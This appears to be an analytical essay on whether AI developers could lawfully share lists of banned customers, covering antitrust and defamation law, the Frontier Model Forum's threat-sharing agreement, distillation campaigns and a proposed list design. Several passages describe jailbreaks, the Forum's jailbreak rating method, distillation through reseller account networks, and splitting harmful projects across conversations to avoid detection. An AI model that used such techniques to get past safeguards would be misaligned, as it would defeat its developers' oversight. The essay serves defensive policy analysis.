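### The European position

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. In *Asnef-Equifax v. Ausbanc* (2006), the Court of Justice applied it to a register of borrowers' debts shared among lenders, which a Spanish association of bank customers had challenged. The Court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the system does not reveal which lender supplied the information, and lenders can join and use it on equal terms.

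Menlo's figures suggest that market concentration would be a problem for an AI ban list. The list would also have to hide A's identity from B, although under the GDPR B must normally tell the tester where an accusation came from. The list's operator could disclose the source to the tester but not to B. B would then find it harder to judge whether the company that issued the warning is usually right.

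### The protection for cyber threat information

In April 2014 the FTC and the US Justice Department said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The agencies had in mind technical details, such as a network address or the signature of a malicious program, which reveal little about a rival's prices or plans. A banned customer's name is a different sort of information. The statement relied partly on general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024, and it has never bound private plaintiffs.

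Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" for cybersecurity purposes. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information it knows to be personal and not directly related to the threat. Under government guidance from 2016, a company sharing details of a phishing email can usually include the sender's address but should normally remove the recipients' names.

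The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify such things as malicious reconnaissance or a method of defeating a security control. The threat has to endanger a computer system or the information on it. The U.S. Code (2020) excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". An AI ban could therefore fall on either side:

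| Reason for A's ban | Would A's warning count as an indicator? |
|---|---|
| Searching company networks for weak login pages | Probably, if it describes the search and the addresses used |
| Sending phishing emails to steal passwords | Probably, including the sender's address |
| Writing fake dating profiles to cheat people out of money | Probably not, unless the scheme also attacks computer systems |
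| Asking for help with a biological weapon | Almost certainly not |
| Signing up from an unsupported country | No |

Even a warning about network intrusion might not qualify if it contained only a name and the word "banned". A could argue that a sign-up email address identifies the attacker, but that argument is weaker if the attacker never used the address in the attack. It is also unclear whether A would keep its protection if it made an honest mistake about the penetration tester, because the Act concerns unauthorised efforts and the tester had permission.

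The exemption is also limited to exchanging information and does not cover a joint decision to refuse someone. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act permits "boycotting" or exchanges of customer lists. A could send B details of an intrusion under the Act, but they could not rely on the Act to protect an agreement to enforce each other's bans. B would also be unwise to send A its full customer list for matching.

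Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them.

The Act may not last long enough for that. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November (Morrison Foerster, *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*). Congress has kept extending it for short periods since. The Act was still in force in early December 2026, but its latest extension, part of a stopgap funding bill, runs only until 11 December (DiMolfetta 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

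The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the information sharing law for ten years and the Senate version would not, according to Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants free-speech provisions in return for a long renewal.

Daniel had seen little change among companies that already shared information, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new groups from starting. AI developers who agreed to share a ban list would be a new group.

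### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mainly on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on the claims.

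The case does not involve bans, and a win for the plaintiffs would not settle whether rivals may warn each other about criminals. Unlike a slowdown, which would affect every subscriber, a ban list would affect few people and leave the product unchanged.

But the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and object only to "collective restraint", according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). A ban list would have to respect the same distinction between acting alone and acting by agreement. The plaintiffs also have to infer an agreement largely from an essay and the public replies to it. A signed promise by companies to enforce one another's bans would be much easier to prove.

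Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Developers planning a ban list could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposal. In 2014 the department gave one to CyberPoint, which planned a platform for sharing cyber threat information. Such a letter would not prevent a private lawsuit like the one Fortune reported.

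The developers' existing exchange avoids the problem by limiting what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists profiling threat actors as a permitted use but does not mention refusing customers.

### The FTC's inquiry into exclusion by platforms

In February 2025 the FTC opened a public inquiry into technology platforms that deny or limit people's access because of their speech or affiliations. The agency's questions included whether the companies had coordinated. In June 2025, as a condition of the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, the FTC barred the merged company from agreeing with others to withhold advertising from publishers because of their politics.

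Neither action was about hackers, and the FTC does not appear to have challenged a shared list of people who commit crimes. But a ban list that included covert influence operations would be much closer to the agency's concerns than one that covered only stolen passwords, because some people on it would say A had banned them for their opinions.

### Defamation

The tester might have a better chance with a defamation claim, which does not require proof of harm to competition. In most US states, a private person has to show that A told someone else a damaging falsehood and was at least careless about whether it was true. A false accusation of crime is among the most damaging.

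A false report can lead to defamation liability even if only a few people receive it. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency told five subscribers that a Vermont builder had filed for bankruptcy, when only a former employee of the builder had. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $350,000, most of it to punish the agency.

It is literally true that A banned the tester, but that is a weak defence if readers would reasonably conclude that the tester had broken into a network. Many states protect honest warnings between people with a shared interest, but a company can lose that protection if it acts recklessly or tells people who have no need to know. A would find it easier to defend a warning to B alone than one to 35 companies.

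Federal law might also protect A. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act shields companies from liability for sharing cyber threat indicators, though it would not cover a warning about weapons work. If the Fair Credit Reporting Act applied to the list, that Act would block many defamation claims unless A had acted with malice or intended to injure the person. That protection might make developers less eager to stay outside the Act.

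### When the listed customer is a competitor

Many of an AI developer's business customers also compete with it. Windsurf, a start-up, offered a coding assistant that ran on Anthropic's Claude by default, while Anthropic sold its own assistant, Claude Code. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan write that Anthropic's executives openly said they did this because they did not want to help OpenAI.

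Anthropic made that decision alone and did not accuse Windsurf of misuse. But suppose A cut off a rival start-up and listed it for "harmful use". Other developers might refuse it too, believing they were stopping a criminal, and A would have used a safety list to remove a competitor from the market. Complaints that a rival is training its model on the listing company's outputs would be particularly hard to assess, because the listing company has both a security interest and a commercial one.

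The start-up's small size would not excuse the boycott. In 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which Klor's, a San Francisco appliance shop, alleged that a department-store chain with a store next door had persuaded manufacturers and distributors not to supply Klor's on fair terms. The Court held that a group boycott is not acceptable merely because its victim is one small merchant.

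If the other developers acted on A's entry in good faith, they might not have joined a conspiracy. A could still face claims for the false accusation, and the others would have to explain why they believed it.

### Grounds, written reasons and an operator

The best protection against this is to let members list people only for defined crimes, such as breaking into a network or making child abuse material. A could then not list a start-up for breaching A's commercial terms without lying about what happened. Ramzanali and Rajan, who want developers to treat similar customers alike, accept that developers can legitimately refuse criminal groups. These narrow grounds would still not distinguish the tester from an intruder.

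B can also write down its reasons for refusing a customer before it closes the account. A note of what B found in its own logs is good evidence that it decided independently, and A's file can help show in a defamation case that A's accusation was true. But a court can order both companies to hand over their files, and a note from B that gives only "listed by A" as the reason helps the tester's case.

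A neutral operator can keep one developer's customer list from another and reject entries that don't fit the grounds for listing, but using such an operator does not make it lawful for developers to agree to refuse customers. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, and their guild ran its own tribunals to decide which dresses were copies. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was wrongful. An operator of an AI list would face less legal risk if it checked and forwarded warnings and left each developer free to accept the customer.

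## What AI developers share with one another now

Six large AI developers have an agreement that lets them warn one another about threats. They signed it in March 2025 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum, the members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

Before that, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. The Forum then spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what else the members could share, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

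### What counts as a threat

The agreement covers three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | Some of the Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Threats directed at gaining unauthorised access to models or manipulating them | Potential threat actors, attack methods, cyber threat indicators |
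| Capabilities of concern | Abilities of models that could cause large-scale harm | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomous action |

"Potential threat actors" may not include the intruder whom developer A has banned, because the definition of a threat covers only threats to the models themselves. Someone who tries to steal a model from A's servers clearly qualifies, but someone who uses A's model to break into a hospital's network is mainly a threat to the hospital.

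Whether A could share the intruder's name may therefore depend on how the intruder got the model to help. If they used a jailbreak, A can say that they manipulated the model. If they simply asked for an ordinary-looking login script, A would have to stretch the definition. Yet developer B needs a warning more in the second case, because B's safeguards would have no jailbreak to detect.

The third category doesn't fill this gap because it covers what models can do, not what customers have done with them. Developer A could tell developer B that its new model is unusually good at finding weak login pages without identifying anyone who used it for that.

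The agreement also focuses on major risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Many of the people developers ban are misusing models in other ways. Of the eight case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, three cover scams, four cover covert influence operations and one covers what the company calls virtual targeting. Most of these probably fall outside the Forum's main focus, though nothing in its announcements prevents two companies from discussing them separately.

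### What a member may do with a warning

Members may use what they receive only for certain purposes. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine:

| Permitted use | What it allows a member to do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve detection and develop threat intelligence, including profiles of threat actors |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at spotting unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse |
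| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |
| Model evaluations | Design tests for safety and security risks |
| Safe development of models | Train models to close known safety gaps |
| Safety research | Advance research on safety and on independent testing |
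| Safety guidance | Inform its internal policies and compliance procedures |

Suspending an account is not on the list. Under a strict reading, B could add A's customer to a profile and look for them, but could not close their account because of A's warning. B could still watch the account, find its own evidence and ban the customer under its own terms. Lantern's procedure is much the same.

A broad reading of "countermeasures" could include suspending an account, although the Forum mentions countermeasures only as something to plan in advance. The Forum does not appear to have published the agreement, so it's hard to know whether the full text deals with bans more directly.

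### The first year's results

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

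These claims are plausible but hard to assess. In its public updates, the Forum doesn't say how many warnings members sent, how many concerned people, or whether any led a company to a harmful account. It also doesn't say whether members exchange identifiers such as email addresses, or how often warnings turned out to be wrong. The Tech Coalition publishes at least a count of what members share through Lantern, so outsiders could see that companies had sharply reduced their sharing of account details in 2025. Outsiders could miss a similar change in the Forum's exchange. The Forum could probably publish yearly totals without helping attackers, although details of a jailbreak would help them.

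The examples suggest that members mostly share techniques. A jailbreak is easy to share partly because the company that receives it can test it on its own model, which it can't do with a report that someone misused another company's model.

The Forum has wanted to widen the exchange since at least February, when it planned a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. In May it was still working on this and was also considering how to share information with governments. It does not appear to have announced that any outside company has joined. The Forum's *Publications* list, which ran to the end of July 2026, included no progress report on the exchange after the May brief.

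The Forum's next major step, late in 2026, also concerned techniques. It released a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is if it unlocks help with cyberattacks. The method combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until 21 December and promises tests of whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly.

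Nobody appears to have published such a test for bans, though it would be fairly simple to run. Investigators at several developers could read the same set of anonymised conversations, some from intruders and some from penetration testers, and separately decide whom they would ban. If they often disagreed, one developer's ban would be weak evidence that another would ban the same user.

### Sharing against distillation

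The best-documented case of developers sharing information about particular actors concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distills their models secretly and against their terms.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the companies announced the plan, but Bloomberg attributed it only to unnamed sources.

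Anthropic had published details of three campaigns that February. It accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the campaign mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
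| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

That is an average of roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The individual requests can also look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that detection is difficult because each of the common methods also has legitimate uses.

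Bans on single accounts did little to stop these campaigns. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers behind them went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The network also mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so a company that received a list of its accounts could easily have blamed people who had only bought cheap access.

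Sharing what the accounts have in common would be more useful. Anthropic noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing in DeepSeek's campaign. It traced the three campaigns to their developers through network addresses, request metadata, and details of the infrastructure the campaigns used. In some cases, industry partners confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

Those partners must have compared information specific enough to recognise the actors, but it is unclear what. Anthropic says it shares "technical indicators" with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, but does not define the term. It could mean only patterns of requests, or also network addresses and payment details, which can identify a person. Neither Anthropic's report nor the opening of Bloomberg's establishes whether the companies exchange account details.

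FDD warns that AI developers who share large amounts of user data to fight distillation might face antitrust cases. In June 2026 the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

Shared information can also go out of date quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A list of suspicious prompts from the previous week would have missed much of the new activity, though the network addresses might have stayed the same for longer.

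Distillation has continued since Bloomberg's report. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that began in early July and tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The sharing may still have reduced the number of campaigns, but there appear to be no figures on how many campaigns one developer stopped because of another's warning.

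Sharing information about distillation is also an odd precedent for sharing a list of criminals. Developers want to stop distillation partly for safety, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and partly because a copy can take their customers. They may well cooperate less readily against a fraudster who doesn't hurt their business.

### How often misuse actors move or return

The case for a shared ban list depends on how many people banned by one developer go on to use another developer's models. The published threat reports confirm that some banned people use several developers' models, but they don't give the share who do.

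OpenAI disrupted over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, and said that it increasingly found actors who seemed to be using more than one AI model. WPTV's *‘Evolution, not revolution’*, a news report on these findings, makes the stronger claim that many of the networks used ChatGPT alongside models such as Claude. OpenAI's "increasingly" could mean a rise from two networks to five, or from ten to thirty.

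In one of OpenAI's cases, an influence operation that probably came from Russia returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts for making videos, apparently with other companies' models (OpenAI). Another developer could have used a warning about this group, because the group needed a video model from somewhere.

OpenAI repeated in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models for different steps of their work. Like the A2Z operation, this doesn't show that bans push people from one company to another.

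Case studies can't show how common either pattern is. Companies choose which cases to publish, and they presumably prefer striking ones. They also see little of what their users do elsewhere. OpenAI may learn that someone uses Claude because the person mentions it in a conversation or because Anthropic publishes a report, but often it won't find out. The share of actors who use several models could therefore be higher or lower than the reports suggest.

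The same problem affects any count of people who return to one developer. Suppose a company recognises 50 of 1,000 banned people when they open new accounts. If it recognises half of those who return, 100 have returned, or 10% of those banned. If it recognises one in ten, 500 have returned, or 50%. The company can't use its own matches to tell which estimate is right, because the people who hide best don't appear in them.

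A shared ban list could easily include the wrong people. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators used a supposed research centre in Latin America as a front, and OpenAI believed that the centre's local employees did not know whom they were working for. A list of everybody connected with the operation would have wrongly included those employees.

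The operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer access in Russia. Their network addresses would have been nearly useless to another developer. OpenAI found that they mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases did not see them use its models to create campaign material. They may have produced that material by hand or with another company's model, but OpenAI had no direct way to find out.

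### Whom the developers warn

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI passed information about both October cases to the relevant authorities. OpenAI also says it shares insights with partners "where appropriate", and Anthropic uses the same phrase about sharing its own intelligence. This leaves each company free to decide whom to tell and how much. That discretion may be sensible, because a warning useful to another developer might be irrelevant to the police, but it also means that a banned customer can't predict who will hear about them.

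According to Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Google found criminals who had used an AI model to discover a previously unknown software flaw and turn it into a working attack. Google told the software's maker, which could fix the flaw before the criminals used it widely. Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told Congress that the group also passes lessons from such cases to Google DeepMind to improve its models. Her written testimony does not mention sending the names of banned users to rivals. In this case, warning the software maker probably did more good than sharing names would have, because fixing a flaw stops every attacker who might have used it.

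Microsoft has made the most specific promise. In February 2024 it published principles for dealing with state-backed hackers and other organised groups that misuse AI. If it finds one of them using another provider's AI service, it says it will promptly notify that provider and share relevant data, so that the provider can check the finding and act under its own policies. That month OpenAI and Microsoft also announced that they had worked together to close accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups.

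Microsoft's promise to notify other providers is close to a shared ban in practice, but narrower than a shared list. Microsoft contacts a provider when it has reason to think the actor is already using that provider's service, so the provider should have activity of its own to examine. The promise does not cover an actor whose next provider is unknown. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many of these notices it has sent.

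### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A Canadian case shows how little a ban can achieve even within one company. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company said it had decided against this because the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan to cause serious harm.

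After the police named the shooter, OpenAI found that the same person had a second ChatGPT account. It told the Canadian government about this and promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's first account, but the shooter still had access to ChatGPT through a second one. Even with its own records of the first account, OpenAI did not connect the two until it had a name. Another developer would have had to make that connection with less information, perhaps only a hashed email address. If the shooter had used a new address, a shared list based on addresses would have missed them.

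Even a match at another AI developer might not have changed much. That developer could have watched the account or refused service, but it could not have visited the shooter's home or taken away a weapon. The police could have looked into the risk, which is why the debate afterwards was mainly about OpenAI's decision not to call them. OpenAI later said it would have reported the account under its revised rules.

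The Frontier Model Forum's agreement was not designed for such a case, since a person who describes violence to a chatbot is not attacking the model. It would also be hard to write a fair rule for listing such people, because novelists write about shootings and some people describe violent thoughts because they want help. OpenAI's reviewers had read this user's conversations before the attack and still could not tell with confidence that the user was different. Another company would have learned much less from an entry labeled "violent content".

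### Plans for new channels

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told US lawmakers that companies need channels to share information with one another and with the government, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could share information about emerging threats with each other and with the government. According to FDD, a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency said in February 2026 that there was no timeline for setting it up. The center does not appear to have opened by early December 2026.

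Meserole told Congress in June that strengthening existing channels would be quicker and more effective than creating new institutions. The Forum runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The argument is still reasonable, because companies share little with people they don't trust, and the six members have already spent more than a year building their exchange.

A government-led centre would also be poorly suited to holding a ban list, because the Stored Communications Act restricts sharing customers' details with the government more than sharing them with another company. If the department received the entries, developers might have to leave out identifying details. The centre could still circulate attack methods and jailbreaks.

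Governments and companies have made a looser commitment in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed in November 2026. It commits signatories to sharing alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. An incident alert need not identify a customer, and the Call does not appear to create a list of banned users.

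Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they had discussed the idea before Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

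Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Reports on the plan do not mention sharing bans, and the companies have not publicly settled what powers the body would have to enforce its rules.

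The companies based the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA keeps a public record of people it has barred, but they are brokers, who have agreed to its rules. A similar body for AI could discipline a developer that ignored its standards. To keep records on developers' customers, it would need separate rules and probably a different legal basis.

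## How a shared ban list for AI misuse would work, and where it would break

Nobody appears to have published a design for a ban list shared among AI developers. The nearest proposals are for sharing threat intelligence. *AI Integrity* proposes an information-sharing centre open to the companies that build the most advanced models, data centre operators and national security agencies, because the government's own plan concentrates on critical industries that use AI. Members would not learn whom another developer had banned.

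Developers could still put together a fairly careful list, mostly from rules that other industries already follow.

### A careful version of the list

Suppose several developers set up an independent body to operate the list, and developer A has just banned a customer for breaking into company networks. The process could work like this:

1. A's investigator checks that the conduct fits one of three grounds: sexually exploiting children, breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission, or trying to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.
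2. A saves the relevant conversations, writes a summary of what the customer did and grades how serious it was.
3. A sends the operator keyed hashes of the customer's identifiers, with the ground, the grade and an expiry date two years away.
4. Developer B checks its customers against the list without revealing them to the operator, and learns only which ones match.
5. An employee of B reads A's summary, looks at the customer's activity on B's service and can ask A for more evidence. B then makes its own decision.
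6. If B restricts the account, it tells the customer that an entry contributed and how to challenge it. B may delay this for a short time to protect an investigation.
7. An independent reviewer who can see A's evidence hears the appeal. If the customer wins, the operator deletes the entry and tells every developer that received a match.
8. Each year, an outside auditor reads the evidence behind a random sample of entries and publishes how many look wrong.

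| Part | Who already does something similar | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow grounds | Lantern, and Uber and Lyft | Shared definitions of AI misuse |
| Evidence on file | Cifas | Keeping private conversations until the entry expires |
| Severity grade | Lantern | One scale for several kinds of AI misuse |
| Protected identifier | HireRight, which matches drivers for Uber and Lyft | Hiding B's customers from the operator |
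| Human review | Lantern and Cifas | Access to A's evidence |
| Notice | Companies that use US consumer reports | A notice that names a list run by technology companies |
| Appeal that binds the list | Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for Cifas markers | An equivalent body for AI users |
| Expiry date | Mastercard and Cifas | A shorter limit |
| Outside audit | BSR, which reviews Lantern's rules and risks | An auditor who reads the evidence behind entries |

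Among the technology consortia, Lantern comes closest. It mainly lacks regular outside checks of its entries and an appeals process whose decisions bind the list.

The grounds for listing someone have to be narrow for practical as well as legal reasons. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can burden members with information that lacks context or priority. If developers listed every breach of their terms, B's reviewers would spend most of their time on people who posed no danger.

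Severity grades would need worked examples, because developers already disagree about how to grade jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that another company may have little interest in a flaw that one company puts in its top category.

Another problem is that B has no activity to examine on the customer's first day. Until its reviewer decides, B could let the customer use the model for most purposes and apply stricter safeguards only in the area that the entry concerns, such as help with breaking into networks. A wrongly listed penetration tester could still write reports and fix bugs, while an intruder would lose help with breaking in. This seems feasible, since Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already lets the company limit a customer's access as well as end it.

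### Requests that look the same, and rules that differ

Telling legitimate users from malicious ones is difficult in biology too, just as it is difficult to tell a penetration tester from an intruder. A vaccine researcher and a person planning an attack may both ask which mutations help a virus spread, and neither has to say why.

Better detection doesn't remove this ambiguity. Some people hide a harmful project by splitting it into innocent-looking requests across many separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026) proposes a system that tracks which capabilities a user has demonstrated, whatever the user claims to want, and combines them across all conversations under one user ID. This could expose a patient intruder, but a tester would demonstrate much the same capabilities, so an investigator would still have to find out who had permission.

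Developers' written rules also differ. The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Elon Musk's Grok models.

| Developer | Cyber misuse | Security testing | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A detailed list, including malware and unauthorised access | Allows lawful testing of one's own systems, or of others' with permission | Bans work on biological weapons, and changing agents to make them deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat |
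| OpenAI | Bans breaching "another's system" and abusive cyber activity | States no general exemption, and bans "unsolicited safety testing" | Bans developing, buying or using weapons, including biological ones |
| Google | Bans content that facilitates malware, phishing or harm to infrastructure | May make exceptions, for example for scientific or educational reasons | Does not name biological weapons, but bans facilitating illegal activities |
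| SpaceXSI | Bans "hacking" | Lets only its official red team, or people with its written consent, circumvent its safeguards | Bans developing biological weapons |

A tester might write a malicious program to check a client's defences, with the client's permission. Anthropic's policy allows this if it is lawful, while Google's policy bans malware but lets Google make exceptions. B would therefore learn very little from an entry that said "malware" unless A also recorded whether it had considered permission.

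The biological clauses differ in a similar way. Anthropic lists its ban on making a biological agent more contagious under a heading about weapons, but the ban's wording doesn't mention the user's purpose, and some legitimate researchers do such work. OpenAI and SpaceXSI ban developing weapons, and whether work counts as weapons development depends much more on its purpose. A shared list would need its own definitions, so that a customer who broke one developer's rules but didn't meet the list's definition would lose only their account with that developer.

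### A user who sought child-abuse imagery

Suppose a user repeatedly asks A's image model for sexual pictures of children. A closes the account and reports the user. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all commit in their policies to reporting such material, and OpenAI and SpaceXSI specify that they report it to NCMEC.

The list would work best here because an innocent explanation is unlikely and developers agree on the rule. B can also do its own check by comparing the user's uploads with known hashes and searching its logs for similar prompts. If it finds nothing, stricter safeguards on image generation would inconvenience an innocent person very little.

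A ban could still be a mistake if the user was testing a safety filter for a charity or somebody else had taken over the account. Text is also harder to judge than pictures. Anthropic bans sexualised descriptions of minors even in fiction, but a novelist who wrote such a scene would not belong on a list of people who try to make abuse images. Limiting the list to imagery and the exploitation of real children could avoid this problem.

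Developers hardly need a new list for this offence. Lantern's "CSAM producer" label already covers adults who use AI to generate sexually exploitative images of children, according to the Tech Coalition. An AI developer that takes part in Lantern, as OpenAI does, could share such a user's details there. Adding notice and a binding appeal to Lantern would be simpler than building a second system.

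### A researcher who took apart a television

In October 2026 OpenAI banned a security researcher known online as log4j from its services after the researcher used its coding tool, Codex, to study the software in a Samsung television. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that OpenAI gave "cyber abuse" as the reason. The researcher owned the television and had published the work two days before the ban, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The researcher also lost about $500 in credit.

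Eleven days later OpenAI restored the account and apologised. One of its engineers had already written that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering (taking a product apart to work out how it functions).

log4j would probably not have ended up on the careful list. The researcher was studying their own television, so none of the three grounds applied, and an investigator who read the conversations should have noticed that. If developers had instead copied one another's bans automatically, log4j could have lost their other accounts within hours of the accusation, and OpenAI's apology would not have restored them.

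The penetration tester is at greater risk of being wrongly listed. A's investigator would see someone attacking someone else's network, and the logs would not include the contract that made this legal. A could ask for an explanation and wait a week before making an entry. But an intruder could forge a contract, so A would have to confirm it with the network's owner, and some testers have promised not to name their clients. The wait would also give a real intruder time to move to B.

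A could skip the wait in the most serious cases, but a false accusation does the most damage in those cases. It may be better to share a temporary entry that permits extra safeguards but not a ban, and that is deleted after a week unless A confirms it.

The wide attention log4j's case drew among programmers may also have helped. An unknown freelancer with the same complaint might wait much longer for an apology.

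### A state-linked group with many accounts

Suppose a hacking group that works for a government has 200 accounts with A and another 200 with B. If the group used different details for every account, A could list all 200 of its accounts and B would still find no matches.

But even professionals get careless. If ten of the accounts at B share a payment card with accounts at A, B would find those ten through the list. Its own investigators could then look for habits the ten have in common, such as working hours or the order of their requests, and perhaps find the other 190.

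Some identifiers wouldn't lead to the people who misused the model. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operators OpenAI banned in October 2026 appear to have controlled their front organisation through an invented person called Mia Clark, and claimed to have used a fake email address that seemed to belong to an education authority. Listing Mia Clark would identify no one, and listing the real authority would accuse the victim of an impersonation.

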